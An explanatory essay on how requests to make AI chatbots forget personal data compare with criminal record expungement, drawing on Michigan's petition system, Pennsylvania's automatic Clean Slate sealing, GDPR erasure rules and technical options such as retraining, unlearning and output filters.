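# Governing requests to make AI models forget, with lessons from criminal record expungement

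## What expungement does and what it means for a model to forget

Expungement legally clears a criminal record so that most people can no longer see or use it. American states have offered it in various forms since the mid-twentieth century. Lawmakers have argued over criminal records for about as long, and researchers have measured what the laws achieve. People now make a similar request of AI chatbot companies when they want a system to stop repeating something about their past. In Europe, the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, gives these requests a legal basis. The rules for AI models are only a few years old, and much about them is unsettled.

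Suppose an American court convicted a woman of theft when she was twenty-two. Ten years later she asks the court to clear her record. A judge finds that the offence qualifies and that enough time has passed, and grants the request. The court and the police close their files, and on most job applications she can now legally say that she has no conviction. She then moves to France, types her name into ChatGPT and reads about the theft.

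OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a form for this. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, she must supply the details that appear, links to the chats, precise reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Her court order helps, because OpenAI accepts a court decision as authoritative evidence that information is wrong or out of date. But the company also considers how long ago the conviction was and whether the public still has an interest in it, and it treats no single factor as decisive. If it agrees, the theft should stop appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI promises nothing more, and websites and search engines will still show whatever they showed before.

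### What clearing a record leaves behind

People seek expungement because a criminal record keeps harming them long after the sentence ends. Miller and Hotchkiss (2024), in *Making the Promise of Expungement a Reality*, a guide for the National Center for State Courts, put the number of Americans with a criminal record at nearly 80 million, roughly one adult in three. They count more than 40,000 laws, rules and policies that restrict these people's access to jobs, housing, student loans, licences and much else. Some of these restrictions apply to people who were arrested but never convicted.

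The name of a remedy does not reliably indicate what it does. NCSL, the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists eight terms in use, from annulment to vacatur, and warns that the same term can mean drastically different things in different states. The CSG Justice Center (2023), a policy organisation that works with state governments, adds that states also give identical mechanisms different names, and that only the statute determines what each one does. Still, Miller and Hotchkiss describe a typical meaning for each of the three most common terms.

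| Remedy | What usually happens to the record | Who may still see or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Expungement (narrow sense) | Courts and police destroy it or separate it from their other records | In some states nobody; in others a single agency, such as the one that runs firearm checks, or anyone with a court order |
| Sealing | The court keeps it and limits access | Often police, judges sentencing a repeat offender, and bodies that vet health workers or police recruits |
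| Set-aside | The law treats the person as not convicted; a sealing order often follows | Anyone, if no sealing order follows |

According to Justia's survey of state law, *Expungement Laws and Forms*, a set-aside in Arizona lifts most of the legal consequences of a conviction, but the record stays public and a court may count the conviction as a prior offence in a later case. Expungement, a stronger remedy, usually lets a person deny the conviction to an employer, but in many states she must still disclose it under oath or when she buys a gun. In many places, clearing a record also covers only the trial court's file, so anyone can still read the records of an appeal in the same case.

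As of March 2024, Miller and Hotchkiss counted 38 states and the District of Columbia that cleared some convictions for both felonies and misdemeanours. Five more states cleared misdemeanours, and felonies only if pardoned. Three cleared only misdemeanours, and four had only narrow special provisions.

Records can be cleared by petition or automatically. Under petition-based clearing, the person has to learn that she qualifies, wait out the statutory period, file the papers, often pay a fee, and persuade a judge. Few eligible people get that far. Under automatic clearing, the state runs a program over its own databases to find and clear the records that meet the legal criteria. Nobody has to apply, but no judge exercises discretion and nobody looks at the individual case. Pennsylvania passed the first of these "Clean Slate" laws in 2018, and eleven states had followed by the time Lageson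 and Corda published *Chasing a Clean Slate* (2024), a history of the field that uses "expungement" for all forms of clearing. Lageson and Corda describe the shift to automatic clearing as one of administrative fairness, since the work moves from the person with the record to the government that created it.

Requests to AI companies resemble expungement petitions. The woman in France has to find the offending chats, copy their links and argue her own case.

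### Why states began to hide records

Lageson and Corda trace the aims of these laws through statutes, court opinions and government reports from the 1950s on. Juvenile courts had begun to keep young people's records confidential early in the twentieth century. From the 1950s the idea spread to adults, on the reasoning that a permanent public record would prevent rehabilitation, then the declared aim of punishment. More than twenty American jurisdictions adopted some form of record clearing, mostly for minor offences and after a long wait. Early computer databases then raised concerns about privacy itself. In *United States v. Kalish* (1967), a federal court found that keeping the fingerprints and photographs of people who had not been convicted served no public good and invaded their privacy. A federally funded report from 1979 used the phrase "record prison" for what people would be released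 from.

Some opponents believed in rehabilitation themselves. In 1970, Bernard Kogon and Donald Loughery attacked sealing as "the big lie". They argued that it taught people with records to deceive employers and excused everyone else from the harder work of forgiving them.

Expansion of expungement largely stopped between the 1980s and the 2000s. Legislators came to treat records as a tool for managing dangerous people, employers took up commercial background checks, and a 1996 federal law required states to tell communities about convicted sex offenders living nearby. But in 1989, in a case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the US Supreme Court shielded the federal government's compiled criminal histories from disclosure. The justices reasoned that each entry might be public in some courthouse, but the labour of finding and assembling the entries had protected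 people in practice. A computerised summary removed this protection, known as "practical obscurity". The reasoning applies fairly well to language models, since training also gathers scattered pages into a single system that anyone can query by name.

Lawmakers have returned to expungement since about 2010, and Lageson and Corda think concern about personal data explains much of its success. In their phrase, privacy became a proxy for rehabilitation, which let politicians support second chances without looking soft on crime. This is plausible but hard to prove from documents because, by their own account, lobbyists mainly cited jobs and economic growth, and privacy was never visibly central to the debate.

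Rewarding rehabilitation suggests a test of how the person has lived since the offence, while regulating personal data suggests a test of whether anyone still needs the information. Clean Slate programs approximate the first test, usually with the type of offence and the number of years without a new one. OpenAI's criteria combine the two, covering both changed circumstances and continuing public interest.

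### The European right to erasure

The woman's request to OpenAI rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It binds the "controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, brings together the regulators that enforce the law, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which reports on an audit of 764 controllers, sets out six grounds for a request. A person can demand erasure when:

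- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose that justified having them;
- she withdraws the consent that allowed their use, and no other legal basis remains;
- she objects successfully to their use, or objects to direct marketing;
- the controller has processed them unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them;
- an online service collected them from a child on the basis of consent.

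Against these stand five exceptions. The controller may refuse so far as it needs the data:

- for freedom of expression and information;
- to meet a legal obligation, or to carry out a public task or exercise official authority;
- for public health;
- for archives in the public interest, for scientific or historical research or for statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work;
- to bring or defend legal claims.

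The exceptions to the duty to erase address journalists' and historians' concerns about the public record. An American expungement order does not directly match any of the grounds for erasure. A legal duty to erase must come from the law of the EU or a member state, so a Michigan judge cannot create one. The woman's best route is probably to object. If a company relies on its own legitimate interests rather than consent, she can object for reasons particular to her situation, and the company must then stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data-protection regulator, treats erasure from AI models mostly as a matter of weighing the person's reasons against the company's.

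### How a model holds a fact about a person

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. Suppose a dozen web pages in the training data mention the woman's name together with the theft. Each time training reaches one of those pages, it shifts a great many parameters by a tiny amount, as it does for every other page in the collection. After training, the model assigns a high probability to words about theft when given her name, but it contains no entry for her. CNIL calls the contribution of any one piece of data "diffuse" and notes that methods for tracing it are still being researched.

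Models reproduce some of their training text almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Mostly, though, they generalise, and it is hard for an outsider to tell the two apart. A sentence about the woman may come from a memorised article, or it may be a plausible but possibly false guess based on what the model has learned about other people. The information may also come from a live web page rather than from the model, because ChatGPT can search the web while it answers. CNIL warns that people can easily blame the model for what another part of the system has fetched, and so send their request to the wrong organisation.

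European regulators consider that the numbers making up a model often count as personal data. An EDPB opinion of December 2024, as CNIL summarises it, found that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. A provider (the company that develops or offers the model) can still reply that it is unable to find a given person's data in the model. CNIL accepts that reply in many cases, but wants the provider to let that person help, for instance by sending the prompts that produced the information. CNIL also recommends that developers of generative models keep a tested set of prompts for checking what a model has retained about someone.

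### Four things a provider can do

The easiest response is to delete the source data and keep them out of later training, since a provider can search a training set and remove documents from it. Even then, it can be unclear what to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants her photographs removed from an image collection, which raises the question of whether the provider should also remove family pictures or pictures where she stands in the background. Deleting the data also leaves the model already in use unchanged. CNIL therefore recommends that providers state plainly whether they have acted on the training data or on the model.

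In retraining, the provider removes the pages from the training set and trains a new model from scratch, so the pages cannot have shaped the new model's parameters. Researchers use retraining as the standard for judging every other method of machine unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. But retraining is extremely expensive. Some methods reduce the cost by organizing the original training so that only part of it has to be repeated. These methods offer the same guarantee, and together with full retraining they are called exact unlearning. However, a developer cannot add them to a model that has already been trained.

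CNIL suggests grouping requests and handling them together in a periodic retraining. The GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, with two more for complex cases, so a provider may need a temporary measure until the next retraining. Cost can also justify refusal. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large model that draws on public sources, and the provider may in principle refuse. In another, a model built for insurers reveals how much a private individual received for a claim, and the provider has to propose some remedy.

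Retraining a model without a person's data may not stop it from inferring facts about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has never seen a certain person's data but has learned from data about many similar people. A user who types in her address and a few personal details may still get a correct inference about her health. People who have older copies of the model can also keep using them, unless the provider gets its customers to replace them.

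In approximate unlearning, the provider adjusts the existing model's parameters instead of retraining it from scratch. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) defines the target as behaviour statistically indistinguishable from that of a model trained without the deleted data. The definition has to be statistical because two training runs on identical data produce different models. Some methods come with a mathematical proof that the result is close to a retrained model, but the guarantee is probabilistic, and nearly all such proofs concern simpler systems, such as classifiers. For chatbots, most methods called unlearning only make certain outputs less likely. They can also damage answers on unrelated subjects, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten data from treated models.

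The last option, an output filter, leaves the model unchanged and blocks certain answers before they reach the user. It is quick and comparatively cheap, but Bogen and colleagues point out that the company may have to keep a fact in order to block it. CNIL would rather companies use general rules to remove personal data from answers than keep a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist has to be protected against theft, and a noticeable gap in what a chatbot will discuss can reveal who asked to have their information blocked.

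Retraining a model is the closest equivalent to destroying a record, and using a filter is close to sealing one. A filter would be enough to keep OpenAI's promise to the woman in France.

### Standing, review and transparency

Any arrangement for clearing records or removing personal data has to settle who can ask, who decides, and what everyone else gets to know.

Standing is the right to make a request and get a decision on it. In petition-based clearing, the person with the record has standing if the statute covers her offence. Standing hardly matters in automatic clearing, because the state acts without a request. OpenAI accepts requests from the person concerned, whether or not she has an account, or from her legally authorised representative.

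Review covers who decides, what test they apply, what evidence they consider and how the decision can be appealed. A judge applies a statute and can hear evidence. A Clean Slate program applies fixed criteria to whatever the database holds. OpenAI weighs nine listed factors using the documents the requester sends, and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Someone unhappy with the result can complain to a data-protection regulator.

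Transparency concerns what the requester, affected third parties, auditors and the public learn about requests and their results. A public list of cleared convictions would undo the clearing, and Lageson and Corda mention lawyers who want even the record of a cannabis expungement sealed. But if no trace of a request remains, outsiders can't check whether a court or company treats similar cases alike. Publishing totals and reasons without names would solve much of this problem. OpenAI's help page lists the factors it considers but gives no totals.

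### Where the analogy is weak

A criminal record is the state's account of its own actions. The court clerk, the police and the central repository hold it, and a statute can name them. An order to clear the record therefore has definite content, and someone can check whether the clerk obeyed it. Nobody can make a comparable list of where a model holds a piece of information.

In expungement, a public authority applies criteria set by a legislature. A request about a chatbot goes to a private company that would bear the cost of granting it, and a regulator normally sees the case only if the person complains. Expungement also changes a person's legal position, including what they may truthfully tell an employer, while OpenAI can change only what ChatGPT produces.

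Another difference is that expungement mostly hides things that happened, while requests to AI companies often concern false claims. CNIL's examples include models that attribute crimes to innocent people or describe living people as dead. The worry about damaging the historical record is serious when a true conviction is hidden, but it has little force when the claim is false.

Expungement is closer to model forgetting than it looks, because it controls only the government's copy of a record. Lageson and Corda observe that dozens of digital traces of an arrest or conviction may exist in public and private hands. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center, a research group that follows these laws, calls the task of getting cleared records off the internet and out of commercial databases "daunting". AI search has added another place for copies to surface. Gizmodo reports on a lawsuit over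 files in which the US Justice Department exposed personal information about survivors of Jeffrey Epstein's abuse. According to the complaint, Google's AI Mode, a search function that writes its own answers, kept displaying the information after the department withdrew it, and Google refused the survivors' requests to remove it.

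## Michigan's petitions for clearing a conviction

Michigan is one of the few places where researchers have measured how many people a petition procedure reaches. Judges there have been able to clear convictions since the Michigan Legislature passed *Setting Aside Convictions* (1965). The state calls the remedy a set-aside, but in practice it is sealing. The record is removed from public view, while the state police keep a copy that courts, prosecutors and some other agencies can consult. Arizona's remedy of the same name leaves the record public. Michigan's retained copies made it possible, decades later, to find out what had happened to the people whose records were cleared.

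### How the petition worked

Suppose a Michigan court convicted the woman of theft. For most of the years that researchers have studied, she could apply to clear the conviction only if it was her sole one. After a 2011 amendment, she could also have up to two minor offences from her youth. The law excluded traffic offences, most felony sex offences and felonies that carry a possible life sentence. She also had to wait five years from her sentence, or from her release if she had gone to prison.

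She then applied under oath to the court that had convicted her, attaching a certified record of the conviction and declaring any other convictions or pending charges. Copies went to the state attorney general and to the prosecutor's office that had brought the case, and either could oppose the application. Another copy went to the state police, with her fingerprints and a $50 fee. The judge could not act until the police had checked the prints against their own files and the FBI's and reported to the court.

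The fee was only part of the expense. *Setting Aside Conviction* (2015), an instruction sheet for applicants in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, tells them to obtain four certified copies of the judgment at $10 each plus $1 a page. Even for a one-page judgment, she would have paid $94 for the copies and the state fee, plus any charge for fingerprinting, and lost a day's pay to attend the hearing.

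If the offence was an assault or one of the misdemeanours that Michigan classes as serious, the prosecutor had to notify the victim. The Michigan Legislature's *2011 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2011) allowed the victim to appear at the hearing and make a written or oral statement. The judge could call for affidavits and other proof, and then had to decide whether the applicant's circumstances and behaviour since the conviction warranted clearing it, and whether clearing it was "consistent with the public welfare". An applicant who satisfied the judge on both could still be refused, because the statute provides only that the court "may" grant the order. The Michigan Legislature's *Act 213 of 1965* (1965) states that a set-aside is "a privilege and conditional and is not a right".

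Michigan has since expanded eligibility. Under the current version of the Michigan Legislature's *Act 213 of 1965*, a person with up to three felony convictions may apply. The National Reentry Resource Center's *Adult Criminal Record Clearance Overview* lists waiting periods of three years for most misdemeanours and five for serious ones. A judge still decides each petition. Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 780.621d*, a person whose petition is denied must normally wait three years to file another. Michigan also passed an automatic clearing law in 2020, which the next section covers alongside similar laws.

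### Sixty-five people in a thousand

Before 2019, legislators argued about expungement with almost no evidence on its effects, because clearing a record hides it from researchers as well as employers. Two law professors, Prescott and Starr, persuaded Michigan to share its data with the names removed. For *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2019), they combined state police criminal histories, including the sealed ones, with the quarterly wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. This let them see who had qualified to have a conviction set aside, who had received a set-aside, and what recipients earned before and afterwards.

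Of the people who became legally eligible, 6.5% obtained a set-aside within five years. Some of the other 93.5% will get one later, but they have meanwhile spent five years looking for work and housing with a public conviction that the law would have allowed a judge to hide. These figures leave out everyone whom the one-conviction rule had already excluded.

Strict judges cannot account for much of this gap. If judges granted every petition, 65 of every 1,000 people applied. If they refused a third, about 98 applied, and if they refused half, 130 did. Even at that last rate, 870 of every 1,000 people never got a decision, so a legislature could not have helped them by telling judges to be more generous.

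Prescott and Starr looked for explanations in the patterns in their data and in interviews with expungement lawyers, and they arrived at six.

Lack of information comes before the others, since a person who has never heard of set-asides cannot decide whether to seek one. The procedure did not require anyone to notify the woman when her five years were up, so she had to learn that the law existed and then work out from a fairly technical statute that it covered her offence.

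The cost of petitioning includes court and police fees, transport and lost wages. A sum like $94 is trivial next to a year of better pay, but it is harder to afford for someone out of work, who has to pay it now for a benefit that depends on a judge's discretion.

Applying would be a burden even if the state waived every fee. An applicant must fill out the forms correctly and deal with a court clerk, a fingerprinting office, the state police and two sets of government lawyers. Each errand is small, but most of these offices are open only during working hours, so an applicant with a job may have to miss work.

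Distrust is harder to fix with a better form. The procedure asks people to return to the court that convicted them, give their fingerprints to the police and invite a prosecutor to comment on their lives. People who have had bad experiences with those institutions may reasonably decide not to apply, even if applying would do them no harm.

Lack of a lawyer makes all of this worse. Courts appoint lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one, but not for people seeking a set-aside, because they are no longer defendants. They can hire a lawyer, find a legal aid clinic with room for them, or represent themselves at a hearing where the other side may have a lawyer.

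The last reason is weak motivation. Some people have steady jobs or have retired, and the old conviction no longer affects them much. Low uptake in this group is not a serious failure of the law. But motivation also depends on the other five reasons. Someone who would not spend three days and $94 on a set-aside might still request one if they only had to tick a box.

How much each reason matters is unclear. Interviews with lawyers are a poor way to find out, because lawyers mostly meet people who know about the law and have sought help, and seldom those who have never heard of it.

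No single reform is likely to close the gap, because the losses at each step compound. Suppose petitioners face six hurdles in a row, each of which stops a bit more than a third of the people who reach it. About 6.5% of the original group would get past all six. Removing one hurdle completely, say by abolishing the fees, would raise that share only to about 10%. The real hurdles are surely unequal and they overlap, so these figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Still, they suggest that a state could really improve its petition procedure and see disappointingly little change.

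### What happened to those who succeeded

Prescott and Starr found that people with set-asides rarely reoffended, which counters the usual objection that expungement exposes employers, neighbours and customers to people who may offend again. Within five years of the order, about 7% had been arrested again, about 4% had been convicted again, and fewer than 1% had a new conviction for a violent crime. These rates compare favourably with those of Michigan's general population, most of whom have never been convicted.

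A reconviction rate of 4% means that two or three of the 65 successful people in the thousand were convicted again. All 65 had gone at least five years since their sentence or release, had been organised enough to file a petition, and had convinced a judge that they had behaved well. They were already a low-risk group when they went to court, so the low rate doesn't show that the set-asides kept them out of trouble. The finding answers the public-safety objection only for the kind of people a system like Michigan's clears. A legislature that wanted to drop the hearing or shorten the wait would be clearing different people, and it would need other evidence about them.

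The result that attracted the most attention is that, within one year of a set-aside, recipients' wages were on average more than 22% above the level expected from their earlier trajectory. If a person's pay had already been rising by 3% a year, that 3% does not count towards the gain.

Prescott and Starr attribute most of the 22% rise in wages to unemployed people finding jobs, and to people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid positions. Few recipients got a raise that large from their existing employer. In an invented example, seven of ten recipients earn $2,000 a month and three earn nothing, for a total of $14,000. A year later, two of the three have found jobs at $1,540 a month and everyone else's wages are unchanged. The total, and therefore the average, has risen by 22%, although eight of the ten people earn the same as before.

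The wage figure may be too high because unemployment insurance reports cover ordinary payroll jobs and mostly miss self-employment and work paid in cash. If someone with a cleared record leaves a cash job for a payroll job at the same pay, her recorded wages rise from zero to a full wage even though her income hasn't changed. The move may well still improve her life.

### Did clearing the record cause the rise?

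People who obtain a set-aside differ from those who don't in ways that affect earnings. They chose to apply, which takes some persistence and perhaps some money. A judge then chose among the applicants, and the statute required the judge to consider how they had been living. Because of this selection, researchers who compared the wages of the 65 who obtained set-asides with those of the 935 who didn't would find a gap even if employers never looked at criminal records.

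For wages, Prescott and Starr compare recipients with their own past, which deals with a good part of the problem. Constant traits, such as schooling or general reliability, were the same before and after the order, so they cannot explain why a person's wages turned upwards at that point. Prescott and Starr also allow for changes in Michigan's economy. A sharp upturn soon after the order fits the idea that the record had been holding wages down. It fits less well with slow, steady self-improvement, which should already show in the earlier wage trend.

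The comparison cannot account for other changes that coincide with the petition. Suppose the woman has spent several years at home with small children. When the youngest starts school, she decides to return to work and applies for a set-aside because she expects employers to ask about her record. Her wages then jump from zero, but some of that jump would have happened with the conviction still on file. Or suppose she loses her job, applies for a set-aside, and finds another job within the year, as many unemployed people do. In both cases, the timing makes the rise in her wages look like an effect of clearing the conviction.

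Prescott and Starr call the rise an effect of the set-aside, and some of it probably is, since employers do ask about convictions and some turn people away because of them. But the 22% rise was measured among people who chose when to apply, so it is likely an upper limit on what the order itself did for them. It is much weaker evidence about the 935 who did not apply. Some of them had little to gain, and others may face obstacles that a clean record would not remove, such as poor health or a long gap in employment. Later studies of automatic clearing, which reaches people who never applied, find no effect on employment on average.

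A better test would compare people who differ only by luck. Researchers could follow applicants whom strict judges refused but lenient judges would have approved. Alternatively, a legal aid clinic with too few lawyers could choose its clients by lottery and track everyone who entered.

### A right that people have to pursue

Someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a fact about her faces most of the obstacles that Michigan's applicants faced, and she has less information than they did. They knew they had convictions, but she may not know what ChatGPT tells a landlord who types in her name. The answer appears on the landlord's screen, so she can't send a link to the chat, and she may get a different answer when she tries it herself.

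Other obstacles are lower, since OpenAI's form does not require a trip to the sheriff or a court appearance. But she must prove her identity to the company she is complaining about, which some people will distrust for the same reasons that others distrust the police. A Michigan order covers both the court's file and the state police's file, whereas a successful request to OpenAI does not affect other companies' models, so she would have to repeat the process with each of them. That reduces the benefit of each request and the motivation to make one.

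The 6.5% figure comes from one state and one procedure, so it is a poor basis for predicting what share of people with good grounds will ask AI companies for removal. But it seems safe to expect that when people must find, understand and pursue a remedy themselves, most of those it was written for will go without it, and those who succeed will tend to be better informed and better advised. Someone with a reputation to protect and a lawyer on retainer is well placed to use such a right. This should bother supporters of a stronger right to be forgotten. It should also bother people who worry about the historical record, since the requests may come disproportionately from people whose past is of public interest.

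No one can currently calculate the equivalent of the 6.5% for chatbots. The state police had a record of every conviction, so Prescott and Starr could count the people who never applied. An AI company can count the requests it receives, but there is no list of the people about whom its model produces false or outdated claims. A low number of reported requests could mean that few people are harmed or that few have found the request form.

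### What a hearing is good for

Michigan's procedure takes a lot of effort, but it lets a judge consider facts that aren't in any database. Two people with identical theft convictions from the same year may have lived very differently since. At the hearing, one can bring a letter from an employer, while the other has to explain an unpaid debt to the victim. If the facts are in dispute, the judge can demand proof, whereas OpenAI has to rely on what the requester sends.

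The hearing also lets people who want the record kept open make their case. The prosecutor gets notice and may object, and the victim of an assault may speak, so someone in the room has a reason to argue the "public welfare" part of the test. A company that decides on the requester's papers alone has to guess how a journalist, a historian or a victim would have answered. This hardly matters when the request concerns a false statement about a private person, but it matters a great deal when it concerns a true statement about a doctor's conviction for harming patients.

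It is unclear how much judges improve the outcome. The low reconviction rates may partly reflect their choices, but the five-year wait and the applicants' own initiative could produce the same rates without any help from judges. To find out, researchers would need to know how refused applicants behaved afterwards. With such wide discretion, two judges may also treat similar people differently. Because the statute makes a set-aside a privilege, even an applicant who meets every stated condition may be refused.

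Michigan's courts can review each petition individually partly because so few eligible people apply. If two-thirds of petitions succeed, the courts hear about 98 cases for every 1,000 eligible people. If everyone applied, the same number of judges would have to hear 1,000. Either waiting lists would grow or hearings would shrink to a few minutes with the file, which would give a judge time to do little more than a computer program could.

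## Automatic record clearing in Pennsylvania and other states

Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law of 2018 replaced hearings with a computer program for a large class of minor records. If a Pennsylvania court had convicted the woman of a minor theft, the program, under the original rules, would have found her case after ten years and started the sealing automatically.

### How Pennsylvania finds the records

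The program mainly covers three kinds of record. Charges that ended without a conviction qualify immediately. Convictions for summary offences, the least serious grade, qualify after five years under FindLaw's copy of the statute, though they originally took ten. Some non-violent misdemeanour convictions also qualify. According to Dauphin County's *Clean Slate, Expungement, and Limited Access*, an explanation from the program's launch, people originally had to have met all their court-ordered obligations and gone ten years without a conviction for any offence punishable by a year or more in prison.

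IT staff at the Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts wrote software to pick out the cases that meet these criteria. Every month the office sends the eligible records to the state police's central repository. For a charge without a conviction, Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2020) gives a deadline of 30 days after the case ends and the defendant has paid any restitution owed to the victim. The state police and the courts concerned check the selection, and a court order then limits access. Under Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023), courts may not give information covered by the order to individuals, websites or agencies outside criminal justice. The remedy is sealing, because police and judges can still read the information.

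The written criteria alone determine who is eligible. Fayette County's clerk of courts warns the public in *Clean Slate and Limited Access* that the office does not make that decision. A single condition can therefore exclude a very large number of people. Pennsylvania at first left out anyone who still owed fines or court fees. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the first round sealed 57% of the nearly 7.5 million non-conviction charges in its data, and that unpaid fines and fees kept the rest public. In 2020 the legislature dropped that condition and kept only the one about restitution, and the state sealed the additional cases in late 2021.

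Pennsylvania's automatic sealing program sealed over 34 million cases and nearly 47 million offences in its first year, according to Pennsylvania Courts' *Over 34 Million Cases Sealed from Public View* (2020). The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, puts the number of people with sealed records at more than 1.7 million in *New Resource Helps Pennsylvanians Understand Clean Slate and Check Their Records*. That would be about 20 cases per person, so the two totals probably don't count the same things. The number of people is the better guide to the program's reach.

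Michigan, where petitions had reached 6.5% of eligible people within five years, began automatic clearing in April 2023. *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025), an audit of automatic clearing laws, cites state police figures showing that less than a year later, the program had completely cleared the records of 283,428 people and partly cleared those of 912,416. It had reached far more people than petitions had, but most of them still had something on their record.

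### Old computers and unclear rules

Other states passed similar laws and then struggled to carry them out. Utah adopted Clean Slate in 2019 and had sealed about 400,000 court records by 2024, but it had a long backlog. That year the legislature paused the program so officials could catch up. Local reporting before the vote described a three-year pause that would last into 2027.

Connecticut's law dates from 2021. By March 2024 it had helped 13,600 people instead of the expected 80,000, and people with more serious records were more likely to still be waiting. Chien attributes the shortfall to outdated technology and unanswered legal and policy questions. Connecticut hired a contractor in October 2024 to speed up the work. In 2025 Chien still described both states' programs as stalled.

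States can take a long time to clear their backlogs. Delaware News (2026) reported in June that Delaware had run its first automated batch and cleared more than 64,000 cases, over three times the total for 2025. The backlog was more than a million cases, so the state would need at least 15 batches of that size to clear it.

All these delays occur because a program can apply a rule only to facts that someone has entered in a database. About 32% of arrests in state criminal-history systems have no recorded outcome, so a program can't tell whether those cases ended in convictions. Information about unpaid restitution may be in a different system from the conviction. Many states also kept eligibility rules written for petitions, with long lists of exceptions that a lawyer could argue about and a judge could interpret.

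Nebraska's automatic restriction of criminal records excludes people who hold or are running for public office, presumably because voters have an interest in their past. This exception also matters for the historical record. A judge could apply it by asking one question at a hearing, but a program would need an up-to-date list of every candidate in the state, with each one matched to the right person in the criminal records.

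### What still appears on a background check

Employers may still see a record after a state passes a clearing law and starts running the program. To measure this, Chien obtained about 200,000 anonymous background checks from a private company, mostly on applicants for gig jobs. The checks dated from 2017 to mid-2018 and from the first half of 2021. Chien studied five states that automatically restrict records of charges without a conviction: Connecticut, Nebraska, New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Chien turned each state's law into rules for sorting records, then counted how often a check included something the law should have hidden.

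On average, 2% of the checks in these states contained such records, ranging from almost none in South Carolina to about 5% in Nebraska. In six comparison states without equivalent laws in force (Arizona, Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas), about 35% of checks contained them.

Many people never had a record of this kind to hide, so the 2% does not imply a 98% success rate. Chien therefore looked at what the checks had contained before the rules changed, which was possible in two states. Charges of this kind fell from 7.2% of those reported to 2.1% in Pennsylvania, and from 16% to 5.3% in Nebraska. From these declines, Chien concludes that the two states cleared roughly two-thirds to 70% of what they should have.

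This estimate is rough because it assumes that the people checked in 2021 resembled those checked three or four years earlier. But it is more informative than the comparison with other states. Pennsylvania and Nebraska had started well below 35%, so much of the gap between 2% and 35% probably reflects other differences between the states.

Either the state or the background-check company could have caused the failures, and the anonymous data could not show which, so Chien rechecked 400 Pennsylvania court records that researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab had found online in 2022, when they should already have been sealed. Two years later, 48% were still on the court system's website. The state was therefore responsible for some of the errors and had not corrected them. The 48% figure does not measure how often the program fails overall, because all 400 records were known failures.

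Bad data explains part of this. Court staff had recorded dismissals in dozens of ways, including misspellings such as "dismisse" and abbreviations that only a local clerk would recognise. South Carolina had much tidier entries, and its lower courts can clear their own non-conviction cases without an order from a higher court. It had the fewest errors, but with only five states it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

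The audit covered applicants for one kind of work, checked by one company. It also dealt with the easiest records to clear, because the rules for clearing convictions involve waiting periods, payments and exceptions. Chien could look only for records that should have been cleared but were not, so the audit could not detect records that a program had hidden by mistake, the error that journalists and historians would worry about most.

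A person can lose the whole benefit of automatic clearing if the system misses one record. Chien estimates that about half to two-thirds of people with an eligible charge in Nebraska and Pennsylvania had nothing else on their record, so a single misspelled entry could cause them to fail a background check they would otherwise have passed.

### Nobody tells the person

People whose records are cleared automatically usually get no letter, so they may not know it has happened, whereas a person who wins a petition gets a court order. Between late 2021 and the end of 2023, researchers interviewed 105 people in California, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Utah whose records qualified for automatic clearing. Many had never heard of the policy, and some learned from the interviewer that the state had probably already sealed their record.

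Most liked the idea of automatic clearing, especially those who had given up on a petition because of the paperwork or the cost, but they disliked having no way to check the status of their records. One man in New Jersey kept searching for his name in the state's records until nothing came up, and took that as confirmation that his record had been cleared. Another was putting off applications for better jobs until he could be sure. People in Utah phoned courts and agencies that could not tell them when their records would be cleared, whereas a petition would at least have given them a case to ask about.

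Partial clearing caused more frustration because the laws covered only certain low-level offences. A person with one eligible and one ineligible conviction might have the eligible one cleared and still fail every background check.

Many also wanted a document to show an employer if the old record turned up again, and some wanted the state that had punished them to acknowledge that the punishment was over. Many had found petitioning miserable, but a few saw the effort as evidence that they had earned forgiveness. Automatic clearing can't provide that evidence because it requires no effort from them.

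The researchers recruited people through advertisements, online panels and referrals, so the interviews do not measure how common these experiences are. They also selected people whose records qualified for sealing but did not confirm that the state had sealed each one. However, a survey of 800 people with records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan supports the main point. Chien reports that 54% to 71% of respondents, depending on the state, had not heard of the law.

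Someone who doesn't know that her conviction is sealed may keep disclosing it to employers who could no longer have found it. Someone the program missed won't complain if she doesn't know it should have covered her. In petition-based clearing, the applicant is most likely to notice a mistake, and automatic clearing loses that check unless the state replaces it.

Some states have started to tell people about automatic clearing or let them check their records. Minnesota courts must tell defendants at the hearing where their case is dismissed that they may become eligible for automatic clearing. Colorado lets people look up whether their own case has been sealed if they can supply details such as the court, the year and an identity number. Utah and Michigan charge people to check their records.

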